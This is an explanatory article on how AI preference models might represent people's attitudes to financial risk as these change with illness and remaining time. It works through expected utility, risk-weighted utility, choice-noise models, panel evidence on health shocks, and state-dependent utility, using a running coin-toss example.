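# How AI models of human values can represent risk attitudes that change with health and remaining time

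## Risk attitude and what a preference model records

A person's risk attitude is how much average outcome they will give up to reduce or increase the spread of possible outcomes. Someone who prefers a guaranteed 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100 is risk-averse, because the two options have the same average and differ only in spread. Risk attitudes vary widely between people and may also change within one person's life. Illness and a sense of having little time left are plausible causes of such changes.

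AI systems that act on people's behalf need some record of their attitudes to risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of two diners, Nate and Kate. Both rate restaurant A more than twice as highly as restaurant B, and both think A has about a 50% chance of having a table, while B is certain to have one. Nate takes the chance on A, while Kate books B. An assistant with only their ratings and the odds could not serve them both. It would also need their risk attitudes, and would have to detect if Kate had once chosen as Nate does.

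### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

The standard account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. It gives each outcome x a number u(x), the outcome's utility, and values a gamble at the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A person who conforms to expected utility theory picks the option with the highest expected utility, so their risk attitude towards money depends entirely on the shape of their utility function u. If each extra thousand adds less utility than the one before, the curve is concave, a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds, and the person turns down fair bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the theory equates aversion to risk with the diminishing value of additional money.

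Economists usually describe the curve with a single number. One of the two most common families of curves is u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log x when γ = 1, where γ (gamma) is the risk aversion coefficient. When γ is 0, the curve is a straight line and spread does not matter. As γ increases, the curve bends more sharply and the person is more averse to risk.

Utility has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it back into money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the gamble. They accept the gamble if this amount exceeds what they would have by declining.

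A woman has wealth of 100 (all sums here are in thousands). She is offered a fair coin toss that would gain her 50 or lose her 30, leaving her with 150 or 70, an average of 110. Before an illness, she accepts. After it, she still has 100 and gets the same offer, but she refuses.

With gamma at 1, the average of the logarithms of 150 and 70 is about 4.63, the logarithm of 102.5. The toss is worth 102.5 to her, a little more than the 100 she keeps by declining, so she accepts. With gamma at 2, utility is −1/x, the average of −1/150 and −1/70 is about −0.0105, and the certainty equivalent is about 95.5, so she refuses. These two curves are convenient choices, not ones identified by her behaviour. The break-even gamma is about 1.34, so if she made no errors, accepting would imply a gamma below that value and refusing would imply one above it.

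### Fitting a preference model to choices

A preference model is the part of an AI system that predicts which outcomes or actions a person would prefer. Developers build one by recording a person's behaviour or choices among options, then searching for the utility or reward function that best explains them. The model can then rank options the person has never faced.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the search needs a rule that connects values to choices with some room for error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the one most common in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility. Between two options this is the logistic rule that economists use. For the coin toss, with values in certainty equivalents (CE), it reads:

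P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (CE − 100)))

The noise parameter λ (lambda) sets how closely choices follow values. When lambda is zero, the woman is equally likely to choose either option, and as it grows, she comes to choose the better one almost every time. If lambda is 0.5, she accepts the toss with a probability of about 77% when gamma is 1 and about 9% when gamma is 2. So even if gamma stays at 1, she would refuse nearly one time in four.

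*Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2014) shows that the most common way to add noise, applying the rule to differences in expected utility, has a flaw: past some point, a more risk-averse person is predicted to be more likely to gamble. A more sharply curved utility function brings the utilities of all outcomes closer together, and the rule treats a small difference as near-indifference. If the rule in the running example uses expected utilities instead of certainty equivalents, with lambda at 1,000 because the utilities are so small, a person with gamma at 2 accepts the toss 38% of the time. Someone with gamma at 3, to whom the toss is worth only 89.7, accepts it almost 50% of the time. A system fitted this way could conclude that a person who is growing more cautious is growing more willing to take risks.

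Certainty equivalents remove the problem when one option is a sure amount, as it is here, but Apesteguia and Ballester find that the problem remains when both options are risky. For the general case, they propose adding the error to gamma, so that each choice reflects a slightly different draw of the person's risk aversion.

A single choice provides little information about gamma, so experimenters ask for many. In a well-known design by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, people choose ten times between a safer lottery (\$2.00 or \$1.60) and a riskier one (\$3.85 or \$0.10), while the chance of the higher prize in each lottery rises from 10% to 100%. A person indifferent to spread takes the safer lottery four times and then switches, and a more risk-averse person switches later. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending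 on the condition.

Clatterbuck and colleagues review evidence that different methods give different estimates of the coefficient and even rank people differently from bold to cautious. Self-reported willingness to take risks in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlates at only about 0.5. There may well be a general trait behind these attitudes, but a gamma learned from one kind of choice mainly describes how a person makes that kind of choice, and is only a loose guide to their attitude to risk in general.

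### A risk attitude outside the utility curve

So far, only the curvature of u has represented her caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that this treats two different motives as one. In Buchak's example, Alice needs exactly \$50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second \$50 as much as the first, but would rather have \$50 for certain than risk ending up with nothing. Both refuse an even chance of \$0 or \$100. Alice refuses because of what money is worth to her, and Bob because of how he weighs a guaranteed minimum against a possible gain.

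To represent Bob, Buchak adds a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing better into a decision weight. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one plus a weighted share of the possible improvement:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) is simply p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) is p², a 50% chance of improvement counts for only 25%, and the person leans towards the worst case.

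If the woman has linear utility, every thousand is worth the same to her. With the chance unsquared, the toss is worth 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 110, and she accepts. Squaring the chance lowers that to 70 + 0.25 × 80 = 90, and she refuses, even though money has the same value to her in both calculations.

If the two forms always led to the same predictions, the choice between them would be a matter of taste. They come apart as soon as the stakes change. Shrink the toss to a tenth of its size, a gain of 5 or a loss of 3:

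| How the model represents her | Worth of +50 / −30 | Worth of +5 / −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma 1 | 102.5, accepts | 100.9, accepts |
| Gamma 2 | 95.5, refuses | 100.8, accepts |
| Linear utility, chance unsquared | 110, accepts | 101, accepts |
| Linear utility, chance squared | 90, refuses | 99, refuses |

A gently curved utility function is almost straight over a short stretch, so a person with a gamma of 2 takes the small toss. The squared weight applies to stakes of any size. For a curved utility function to refuse the small toss as well, gamma would have to rise to about 13, and a person with that gamma would also turn down an even chance of losing 6 or winning any sum whatever. Buchak relies on a general form of this result, a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. It shows that under expected utility, someone who at every level of wealth refuses to risk \$100 for an equal chance of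 winning \$110 must also refuse to risk \$1,000 for an equal chance of any gain, however large, which hardly anyone would do. A system that learned gamma from small purchases and applied it to a pension could make serious mistakes.

The economist Maurice Allais produced a second line of evidence in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Most also prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility curve yields both preferences. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.10 × u(\$5m) to be greater than 0.11 × u(\$1m), while the second requires it to be smaller. Squared weights allow both preferences, for instance if \$5 million has twice the utility of \$1 million.

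Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends the standard theory by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way is to describe outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing after passing up a guaranteed million counts as "nothing, and regret". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objection is that with fine enough descriptions the theory no longer rules anything out. The encyclopedia also lists objections to Buchak's theory, including that people who follow such rules may turn down free information or make plans they later abandon.

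Much of this dispute is about what is rational, which a preference model can leave open. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that Buchak's theory is formally identical to one that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982 to describe how people choose. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) likewise defends the theory only as a better way to describe and interpret what real people do. Clatterbuck and colleagues, however, find no consensus on which theory of risk fits behaviour best, and they advise developers against building any of them into a system as the truth. They favour keeping utility and risk attitude separate. Kate avoids restaurant A because she dislikes the gamble, while another diner, Tate, avoids it because he dislikes the food. A model that merged the two quantities could predict both bookings but could not represent the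 difference in the diners' reasons.

The woman's refusal doesn't show whether her caution comes from her utility function or from the extra weight she gives the worst case. If her utility was logarithmic before the illness and still is, she would switch from accepting to refusing if she shifted just enough weight to the worst case for the weight on winning to fall from 0.50 to just under 0.47.

### Risk attitude and risk capacity

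Both gamma and the risk function describe a person's willingness to take risks. Risk capacity, by contrast, is how much loss the person's circumstances can absorb. If the woman must pay 80 for care next year, a fall to 70 leaves her short however she feels about gambling. A person's willingness to take risks can be much higher or lower than their capacity.

Her choices depend on both her gamma and her wealth, so a change in one is easily mistaken for a change in the other. Suppose treatment had cost her 30 and left her with 70. The same toss would now lead to 120 or 40, which is worth 69.3 to her, so she would refuse it even though her gamma is still 1. (The break-even level of wealth is 75.) A system that still believed she had 100 would infer a gamma above 1.34, and might go on treating her as cautious after her savings had recovered. It can avoid this mistake only by keeping an up-to-date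 record of her savings, income and obligations alongside her choices. The running example holds her wealth at 100 on both occasions to rule out this one explanation.

### The static-preference assumption

Most preference models rest on the static-preference assumption that one fixed reward or utility function describes a person at all times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of aligning AI systems with a reward function learned from a person, along with the assumption that preferences are independent of context. They add that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences change. The static-preference assumption is attractive because it allows every choice a person has ever made to count as evidence about the same few parameters.

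A static model describes the woman poorly. She accepted an offer once and refused an identical one, and the best the model can do is give each choice a probability of 50%. It can do this with gamma at about 1.34, where she is indifferent to the toss, or with lambda at zero, where her choices carry no information about what she wants. Both settings fit the data equally well, but if her gamma was in fact 1 and later became 2, neither describes her correctly at any time.

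Her refusal might reflect a new attitude to risk, represented by a sharper bend in the curve or a heavier weight on the worst case. Or her attitude might be the same, but her circumstances might differ in some way other than wealth. Illness may have altered what money can do for her, she may carry new risks, or she may have less time to recoup a loss. The refusal might also be noise, because she was having a bad morning or misread the offer. With lambda at 0.5, a system that treats the refusal as noise will predict about a 77% chance that she accepts the next such toss, while one that infers a gamma of 2 will predict about a 9% chance.

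## Whether people take fewer financial risks after their health declines

If illness usually made people more cautious with money, a preference model could have predicted the woman's refusal from her medical record. Comparing sick people with healthy ones cannot show whether it does, because those who fall ill may already have been more cautious. In *Health Shocks and Risk Aversion*, Decker and Schmitz (2015) found that people in Germany who later suffered a sharp decline in health had already rated their willingness to take risks at 4.04 out of 10, on average, compared with 4.48 for everyone else. Better evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions over several years.

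### Evidence of a shift towards caution

Decker and Schmitz used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey. They measured health by grip strength, which medical studies link to chronic disease and mortality, to avoid relying on people's descriptions of their own health. Every two years, interviewers asked about 5,000 people to squeeze a measuring device as hard as they could. Decker and Schmitz counted a loss of at least 25% between two measurements as a health shock, meaning a large decline in health over a short period. This definition fit 514 of their 10,034 observations.

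The survey also asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Decker and Schmitz compared the later answers of people who had a health shock with those of people who didn't, giving more weight to people in the second group who resembled the first in earlier risk willingness, health, age, income and other respects. A health shock lowered risk willingness by about 0.25 points, or 11% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). The change was concentrated at the cautious end of the scale. After a health shock, 51% of people rated themselves at 3 or below, compared with 43% of the weighted comparison group.

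The effect was larger for people who lost more strength, rising from 0.15 points for a loss of at least 20% to 0.29 points for a loss of at least 30%. This is what one would expect if declining health was the cause, but the method cannot rule out other causes. A bereavement between the two interviews, for example, could have both weakened people and made them more cautious. *Health shocks and risk aversion* (2016), the published version of the study, reports that the effect lasts for at least four years and that changes in income do not seem to explain it.

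The largest of these studies, *Changing attitudes to risk at older ages* (Banks, Bassoli and Mammi, 2019), covers 14 countries. It followed about 25,000 people who were between 50 and 75 when interviewers first asked how much financial risk they would take with their savings. Interviewers repeated the question two or six years later. Nearly three-quarters of all answers were "none", so Banks and colleagues studied only whether people gave that answer. Growing ten years older raised the probability of refusing all financial risk by about 5 percentage points, or by 2 to 3 points once Banks and colleagues accounted for income, retirement, widowhood and similar changes.

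Banks and colleagues attribute about half of the increase in caution with age to health shocks, retirement and changes in marital status. Their results suggest that health plays a smaller role than this implies. The effect of age shrank before they added any measure of health to the model, and adding one did not shrink it further. Poor health made people more cautious at every age, but it explains little of the difference in caution between older and younger people.

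The size of the health effect depends heavily on how researchers measure health, as both studies show:

| Sign of declining health | Change in 0–10 risk willingness (Decker and Schmitz) | Change in probability of refusing all financial risk (Banks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of at least 25% of grip strength | −0.25 | not measured |
| Poor or worsening self-rated health | −0.16 | +5 points |
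| New diagnosis | −0.09 | +0.7 points |

A diagnosis has the weakest effect in both columns. One reason may be that many diagnoses were for conditions such as high blood pressure, which people may barely notice. But when Banks and colleagues separated stroke, cancer, heart disease and lung disease from milder conditions, the serious diagnoses had no larger effect than the others. The 5-point figure for self-rated health probably overstates the effect of a decline in a person's health, because the statistical model also uses differences between people. Some people may have been both unhealthy and cautious from the start, and a gloomy mood could lower a person's answers to both questions.

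### Evidence of little or no change

The main evidence for stable attitudes comes from Sahm's (2007) *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, which analysed 18,625 answers that 12,003 Americans aged 45 to 70 gave between 1992 and 2002. Interviewers asked them to imagine choosing between two jobs. One guaranteed their current income for life, while the other had an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. The interviewers then made the possible cut larger or smaller, depending on the answer. Because the question states the odds and the stakes, Sahm could convert each person's answers into a range for their risk tolerance, which is 1 divided by gamma.

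A first diagnosis of heart disease, stroke, cancer or lung disease lowered risk tolerance by an estimated 9%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Among people who took part in every wave of the survey, the fall was 15% and statistically significant. Ageing lowered risk tolerance by 1.7% a year. The state of the economy mattered more than a diagnosis or ageing over the same decade. Risk tolerance rose by about 36% as consumer confidence rose between 1992 and 2000. Changes in a person's own income and wealth had almost no effect, which fits the German finding that lost income does not explain the greater caution after a health shock.

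Sahm concludes that risk tolerance is fairly stable. Of the variation she could trace to people's recorded characteristics, 73% came from lasting differences, such as sex, race and education, and only 27% from things that changed over time. But recorded characteristics explain little of how people answered. Unexplained variation that came and went between interviews was more than ten times as large. Sahm treats this variation as error in answering, but acknowledges that it may hide real, short-lived changes in attitude.

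*Stability of Preference against Aging and Health Shocks* (Hashimoto, Ichimura and Shimizutani, 2013) found no systematic effect of health shocks on risk attitudes. The study used the 2007 and 2009 waves of the Japanese Study of Aging and Retirement (JSTAR). Interviewers offered 1,334 people a choice between a guaranteed pay rise for one month and a lottery that would give either a larger or a smaller one. Between the two waves, 36% of them became more cautious and 41% became bolder.

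Hashimoto and colleagues report that Japanese men newly diagnosed with cancer, stroke or heart disease were less likely than other Japanese men to become more cautious. They also report that men who developed difficulty moving around were less likely to become bolder, both in Japan and in an American comparison group. However, their list of variables defines the mobility measure as recovery from an earlier difficulty, so this second result is hard to interpret.

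The study, which its authors call preliminary, had little chance of detecting a modest effect. At most about 55 people had a new diagnosis of one of the three diseases, and the researchers excluded nearly a quarter of respondents for giving inconsistent answers.

### What couples do with their savings

In *The effects of health shocks on risk preferences*, Rice and Robone (2022) studied what older American couples did with their money between 1992 and 2008, rather than what people said they would do. After a man's first diagnosis of heart problems, cancer or stroke, the share of the couple's financial wealth in stocks and bonds fell by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 41%. The probability that the couple owned any such assets fell by 1.6 points, although the evidence for that change was weaker. A woman's diagnosis had no detectable effect on either measure.

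Despite this result, illness may still change women's attitudes to risk. Nearly two-thirds of the people with a health shock in the German study were women. If men alone accounted for the German result, their willingness to take risks would have to have fallen by an average of about 0.7 points, nearly three times the reported effect. Perhaps the men in these American couples made more of the investment decisions, so a change in a woman's attitude had less effect on the couple's savings.

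People also change their portfolios for reasons unrelated to their attitude to risk, such as selling shares to pay for treatment. In a study reviewed by Rice and Robone, Berkowitz and Qiu (2006) suggest that health shocks alter portfolios indirectly, by reducing a household's financial wealth. Other studies in the review differ on who responds and which measures of health matter. Love and Smith (2010) found a small effect of poor health for married couples and none for single people, while Bressan and colleagues (2014) found that only self-rated health mattered.

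### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is more about statistical certainty than the size of the effect. The German estimate was statistically significant and Sahm's was not. The German estimate for a new diagnosis, 0.09 points, is about 4% of a standard deviation. Sahm's estimate of a 9% fall in risk tolerance is about 5% of a standard deviation if the spread includes the noise in people's answers, as the German figure does. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and lists of diseases, but it suggests that they found similar effects.

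The questions also measure different things. A person asked about risk "in general" may think of ladders and icy pavements, and a frailer person has good reason to avoid those even if their attitude to financial risk has not changed. Banks and colleagues' question about savings is closer to the coin toss, but someone who expects large medical bills might answer "none" because their risk capacity has fallen. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether people's underlying risk preferences changed.

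Sahm's question about hypothetical jobs comes closest to measuring gamma, because the odds and stakes are the same in every interview. But people found the question difficult, and the rank correlation between their answers in different years was only 0.18. The stakes were also much larger than in the Japanese question, which concerned one month's pay and offered only gains. Illness might make people more afraid of losing a third of their income for life without affecting how they choose between two pay rises.

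A change in attitude to financial risk also may not carry over to other kinds of risk. In *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, patients and staff tended to be more cautious with their health than with money. Hashimoto and colleagues found that attitudes to risky pay did not predict whether people skipped health check-ups.

Panel studies lose people who die or become too ill to answer, so they provide the least information about those whose health declines fastest. Most people who refused the grip test in Decker and Schmitz's study did so because of poor health, so Decker and Schmitz expect their estimate to be too low. Banks and colleagues set an upper age limit to reduce the number of deaths between interviews, which excludes the oldest people. Sahm's estimate is larger for people who took part throughout, which also suggests that the answer depends partly on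 whom researchers can follow.

Banks and colleagues grouped their countries by type of welfare state. They detected no difference between the groups in how an additional disease affected people's willingness to take financial risks, although people's general willingness to take them did differ. This result does not support differences between health systems as another explanation, even though illness costs patients far more in some countries than in others.

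### What a diagnosis reveals about one person

Even if an average shift towards caution is real, it is little help in predicting any individual's attitude to risk. If the German ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had suffered a health shock would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the matched group only about 53% of the time.

The average may also hide opposite reactions. Decker and Schmitz suggest that fear could make people more cautious after a health shock, and they cite an experiment in which the threat of electric shocks had this effect. Kokot points out in *Does a Spouse's Health Shock Influence the Partner's Risk Attitudes?* that serious illness in the family can also remind people to enjoy life, which might make them more willing to take risks.

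Rice and Robone found large differences by personality. When a man fell ill, the share of the couple's wealth in stocks and bonds fell by 4.6 percentage points if his neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress) was above the median, but by only 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero, if it was below. The share also fell more in couples where the man was less outgoing. These results depend on personality being stable, because the survey measured it only from 2006 to 2008, after many of the men had fallen ill.

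A person's earlier attitude to risk may also matter. *Health shocks, risk preferences and annuity choices* (2026) examines whether people who received a first cancer diagnosis around retirement chose an annuity, which pays an income for life. The diagnosis reduced the value of an annuity by 30%, but the proportion of people choosing one fell by only 5%. The fall came from risk-averse people, with no change among risk-tolerant people. Because an annuity is worth less to someone who expects to die sooner, these choices reflect remaining time as well as risk attitude.

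An average effect would change the prediction for the coin toss only a little. Suppose the woman's gamma was 1 and her diagnosis lowered her risk tolerance by 15%, the larger of Sahm's two estimates. Her gamma would rise to about 1.18. The toss would be worth 101.2 to her, so she would still accept if she made no errors. With lambda at 0.5, the probability that she accepts would fall from 77% to 64%.

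Her risk tolerance would have to fall by about a quarter for her gamma to reach the break-even value of 1.34. A 15% fall would change the decision only for people whose gamma was between about 1.14 and 1.34 before the diagnosis. Someone with the average gamma in Sahm's sample, 9.6, would refuse the toss before and after the diagnosis.

A system that learns only of a diagnosis may reasonably lower its estimate of the person's risk tolerance by about a tenth and become less certain of it. It has no grounds for moving their savings into safer assets or ceasing to show them risky options. If the woman then refuses the toss, the system should not attribute her refusal to the usual effect of illness, which is too small to explain it.

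## Utility that depends on health

Illness can make money less useful to a person, who may no longer be able to travel, or more useful, if they now need to pay someone to cook and clean. Economists represent such changes with a state-dependent utility function, u(c, h), which depends on the person's money, c, and health, h. Such a change might explain why the woman refused a coin toss she had once accepted, but only if health enters her utility function in a particular way.

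### Scale effects and curvature effects

A simple version of the function treats health as a multiplier:

u(c, h) = φ(h) × v(c) + ψ(h)

Here v is an ordinary utility curve, such as the logarithm. The factor φ (phi) measures how much money matters in a given state of health, and ψ (psi) measures how good or bad that state is regardless of money. A change in φ alone is called a scale effect. For example, if φ is 1 in good health and 0.8 in illness, the marginal utility of money (the utility that a little extra money adds) is 20% lower in illness at every level of wealth.

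A scale effect does not change a person's risk attitude. For any utility curve, the risk aversion coefficient is

γ = −c × u″ / u′

where u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. In the formula above, the slope is φv′ and its rate of change is φv″. The φ on the top of the fraction cancels the φ on the bottom. The term ψ has already dropped out, because it does not vary with money.

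The cancellation also appears in the coin toss. When the woman is ill, the certainty equivalent (CE) solves

φ log(CE) + ψ = ½[φ log(150) + ψ] + ½[φ log(70) + ψ]

Subtracting ψ from both sides and dividing by φ leaves the same equation as when she was healthy. The toss is still worth 102.5 to her, so she accepts it. Money may matter much less to her now, but this applies equally to what she could win and what she could lose.

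A curvature effect is a change in how sharply the curve bends. Suppose her utility is log(c) in good health and −100/c in illness, so that her gamma rises from 1 to 2. (The 100 only sets the scale, so that marginal utility at her current wealth is the same in both states.) The table gives marginal utility in illness as a percentage of marginal utility in good health:

| Effect of illness | At wealth of 70 | At 100 | At 150 | Worth of the toss |
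|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale only (φ = 0.8) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 102.5, accepts |
| Curvature only (gamma from 1 to 2) | 143% | 100% | 67% | 95.5, refuses |
| Both | 114% | 80% | 53% | 95.5, refuses |

With a curvature effect, illness makes the money she could lose more valuable relative to the money she could win. Gamma changes only if the percentages differ between levels of wealth. For her gamma to rise from 1 to the break-even value of 1.34, the percentage at 150 would have to be about 23% lower than at 70.

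Illness could have this effect if it changes what she buys. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2009), in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function*, point out that people enjoy some goods, such as travel, more in good health, while others, such as prepared meals and help with self-care, can make up for poor health. If she would spend her first thousands on care and her last thousands on travel, illness makes the first thousands more valuable and the last thousands less valuable, so her utility curve bends more sharply.

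Illness could also make a person more willing to take risks. *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence* (De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Amo-Agyei which found that illness raises the value of luxuries more than that of necessities. That would make the utility curve straighter and so reduce risk aversion. The panel studies of risk attitudes after illness come closest to direct evidence, and they suggest at most a small average rise in risk aversion (gamma).

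A scale effect can still distort a model's predictions if the model applies the logistic choice rule to expected utilities, because φ then multiplies the difference between the options, just as the noise parameter lambda does. With gamma at 1 and lambda at 50, the predicted probability that the woman accepts the toss is 77% when she is healthy and 73% when φ falls to 0.8. Her valuation of the toss hasn't changed, but a system fitted this way could mistake the lower value of money for carelessness. Applying the choice rule to certainty equivalents instead avoids this error too.

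### Where the scale effect matters

The factor φ cancels whenever the person would be in the same state of health under every outcome of a gamble. It also cancels if she does not yet know whether she will fall ill, provided that the gamble's outcome does not depend on her health and illness would not change her wealth. It does not cancel when the payoff depends on her health, as it does with insurance.

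Suppose the woman is still healthy, has 100, and faces a 20% chance of an illness that would cost her 30. An insurer offers cover at a fair price, 0.2 for each 1 that it would pay out if she fell ill. Brown, Goda and McGarry, in *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility* (2016), use a model of this kind to show that people buy more cover the more they value money in the sick state. The best amount of cover makes marginal utility the same in both states:

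φ × v′(wealth if ill) = v′(wealth if healthy)

If φ is 1, she wants the same wealth whether she is ill or healthy, so she pays 6 for full cover and has 94 in either case. If φ is 0.8 and gamma is 1, she wants only 80% as much wealth when ill as when healthy. She buys cover of 10.4 and ends up with 97.9 if she stays healthy or 78.3 if she falls ill. This modest scale effect reduces her insurance by about two-thirds, although it would make no difference to the coin toss.

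The amount of insurance she buys depends on gamma as well as φ. If gamma were 2 and φ were still 0.8, she would buy cover of about 20, because a person with a more sharply curved utility function is less willing to accept unequal outcomes. Her response to the coin toss depends only on gamma.

If φ were greater than 1, she would want a policy that paid out more than the illness cost her. Finkelstein and colleagues know of no health insurance that does this, presumably because it would give people a reason to claim more care than they need. Someone could therefore value money more when ill without this appearing in insurance records.

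Saving for illness involves the same trade-off over time. Someone who expects money to be worth less to them in poor health has reason to spend more while they are well, and someone who expects it to be worth more has reason to save more.

### Whether illness raises or lowers the value of money

Researchers disagree about the direction of the scale effect. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, estimated it from the happiness of older Americans. If money is worth less in illness, richer people should lose more happiness than poorer people when they fall ill, because they lose more of the benefit of having money. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases lowers the marginal utility of money by 10% to 25%, relative to its level with no chronic disease.

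This method treats reported happiness as a measure of utility, so a given change in happiness represents the same change in utility for rich and poor people. In their 2009 review, Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that other plausible ways of converting happiness into utility could change both the size and the sign of the method's estimates. The review's estimates range widely. Lillard and Weiss, who inferred spending from older Americans' income and assets, found that marginal utility was 55% higher during illness. Sloan and colleagues, who asked people about hypothetical risks of multiple sclerosis, found that it was 92% lower.

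In *Fit to consume*, Leive and Sun (2025) used monthly surveys from 2015 to 2019 to measure how the spending of 12,742 people in Singapore, most of them in their fifties and sixties, changed as their health changed. They combined each person's diagnoses into a health index. When health worsened by one standard deviation, spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 1.5%, with clear falls in spending on food, restaurants and holidays. They estimate that the marginal utility of money is 3.5% higher for each standard deviation of better health.

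People might also spend less because illness has left them short of money. Leive and Sun think this unlikely, because people with large medical savings cut their spending about as much as people with small ones. Their estimate depends on risk aversion, measured by gamma. A person with a high gamma dislikes cutting back more, so a given cut implies a larger fall in the value of money. Leive and Sun measured gamma only once, using hypothetical choices between jobs, and assumed it stayed the same for the whole period, so their study provides no evidence on whether illness changes it.

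*Health and consumption preferences* (Kools and Knoef, 2019) found the opposite sign in Europe. It used a survey that asked older Europeans how easily their household could make ends meet. If a person's answer worsens after they fall ill but their income has not changed, they presumably need more money to maintain the same standard of living. An earlier version of the work, in *Essays on wealth, health, and data collection* (Kools, 2018), estimated that people who developed difficulty with everyday activities such as dressing or bathing needed 13.3% more income (95% confidence interval about 4% to 22%). Medical bills did not seem to explain the result.

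Needing more money has two opposite effects on its marginal utility. Each euro buys less comfort, which makes it less valuable, but the person is also less comfortable, which makes additional comfort more valuable. Together, these effects multiply marginal utility by 1.133 raised to the power γ − 1. Kools assumed a γ of 3, which gives an increase of 28%. A γ of 2 would give 13%, and a γ of 1 would give no increase. In all three cases the need grows in proportion to income, so this is only a scale effect and would not change the woman's answer to the coin toss.

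De Donder and colleagues used later data from the same survey, covering 17,931 people, and let the effect of illness vary with income. On average, people needed between 2% and 18% more income after their health declined, depending on the measure of health. Poorer people needed a larger increase than richer people. When the measure was difficulty with everyday activities, people with an income of about €18,000 a year needed no increase. They conclude that illness lowers the marginal utility of money for people on low incomes and raises it for people on the highest incomes.

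Kools and Knoef would draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern, because they take a need for extra income as evidence that money is worth more in illness. The two studies differ because their utility functions have opposite signs at realistic incomes. With a gamma of 3, utility is negative, so multiplying it by more than 1 lowers it, and a person would need extra income to return to their original utility. De Donder and colleagues use the logarithm of income in euros, which is positive for any realistic income. Multiplying it by more than 1 raises it, so the person would need less income. If they had measured income in millions of euros, the logarithms would have been negative and the signs would have reversed.

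Utility has no natural zero, so a conclusion that depends on where zero is set is weak evidence about how illness affects the value of money. The finding that poorer people need more extra income is better supported.

Brown and colleagues asked Americans to plan for hypothetical disabilities. In one question, people imagined a 50% chance of being healthy at 80 and a 50% chance of living in a nursing home because of poor physical health, then divided \$10,000 between the two possibilities. The researchers told them that the basic cost of the nursing home was already covered and that extra medical spending would not lengthen their lives, so that only the usefulness of money in each state should affect the answer. Other versions described mental decline, or a disability that prevented people of working age from doing their job.

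| Type of disability | Average share given to the disabled state |
|---|---|
| Physical, prevents work | 49% |
| Mental, prevents work | 45% |
| Physical, requires long-term care | 36% |
| Mental, requires long-term care | 32% |

Health made a difference to most people's answers even for physical disabilities that prevent work, where the average was 49%. Only about a third of people divided the money evenly in that case, and close to 15% gave everything to one state. Age, sex, income, wealth, education and similar characteristics explained 4% or less of the variation in answers. But people who gave more than others to one kind of disability also tended to give more to the rest, which suggests that the answers reflect lasting differences between people.

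Brown and colleagues calculate that φ is 0.55 for physical disabilities that require long-term care, but they warn against using the answers to set its exact value. Their calculation assumes logarithmic utility and treats the \$10,000 as all the money the person would have. If someone already had \$100,000 in either state and gave 36% of the extra \$10,000 to the disabled state, φ would be about 0.97.

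People with higher incomes gave less to the health states that required long-term care. Brown and colleagues suggest that richer people spend their extra money on things like travel and fine dining, which require good health. But De Donder and colleagues suggest that richer people can buy comfort and care at home, which makes money more useful to them when they are ill. Each explanation is probably true of some people.

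The type of illness seems to matter too. Kools found that money was worth more to people with physical limitations but less to people with cognitive ones. If a preference model's only information about someone is that they are ill, there is therefore no good reason to assume that illness makes money worth more or less to them. The model could start with φ at 1, allow for substantial error in both directions, and revise the estimate when there is information about what the person needs and still enjoys.

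### Risk aversion over health itself

The function u(c, h) can also be curved in health, and this curvature represents a person's attitude to risks to their health. Conventional cost-effectiveness analysis values equal improvements in health equally, however ill the patient was at the start. The health economists Darius Lakdawalla and Charles Phelps developed an alternative, generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), in which an improvement can be worth less the healthier the patient already is.

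Suppose health runs from 0 to 1 and its utility is logarithmic. An improvement from 0.3 to 0.4 is then worth about 2.4 times as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9. A treatment that is certain to raise health to 0.5 is better than one that is equally likely to lead to 0.3 or 0.7, although the average result is the same. GRACE thus builds risk aversion into the value of a treatment. But this curve describes gambles with health and does not determine how the woman should respond to a gamble with money.

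### Why choices cannot separate beliefs from values

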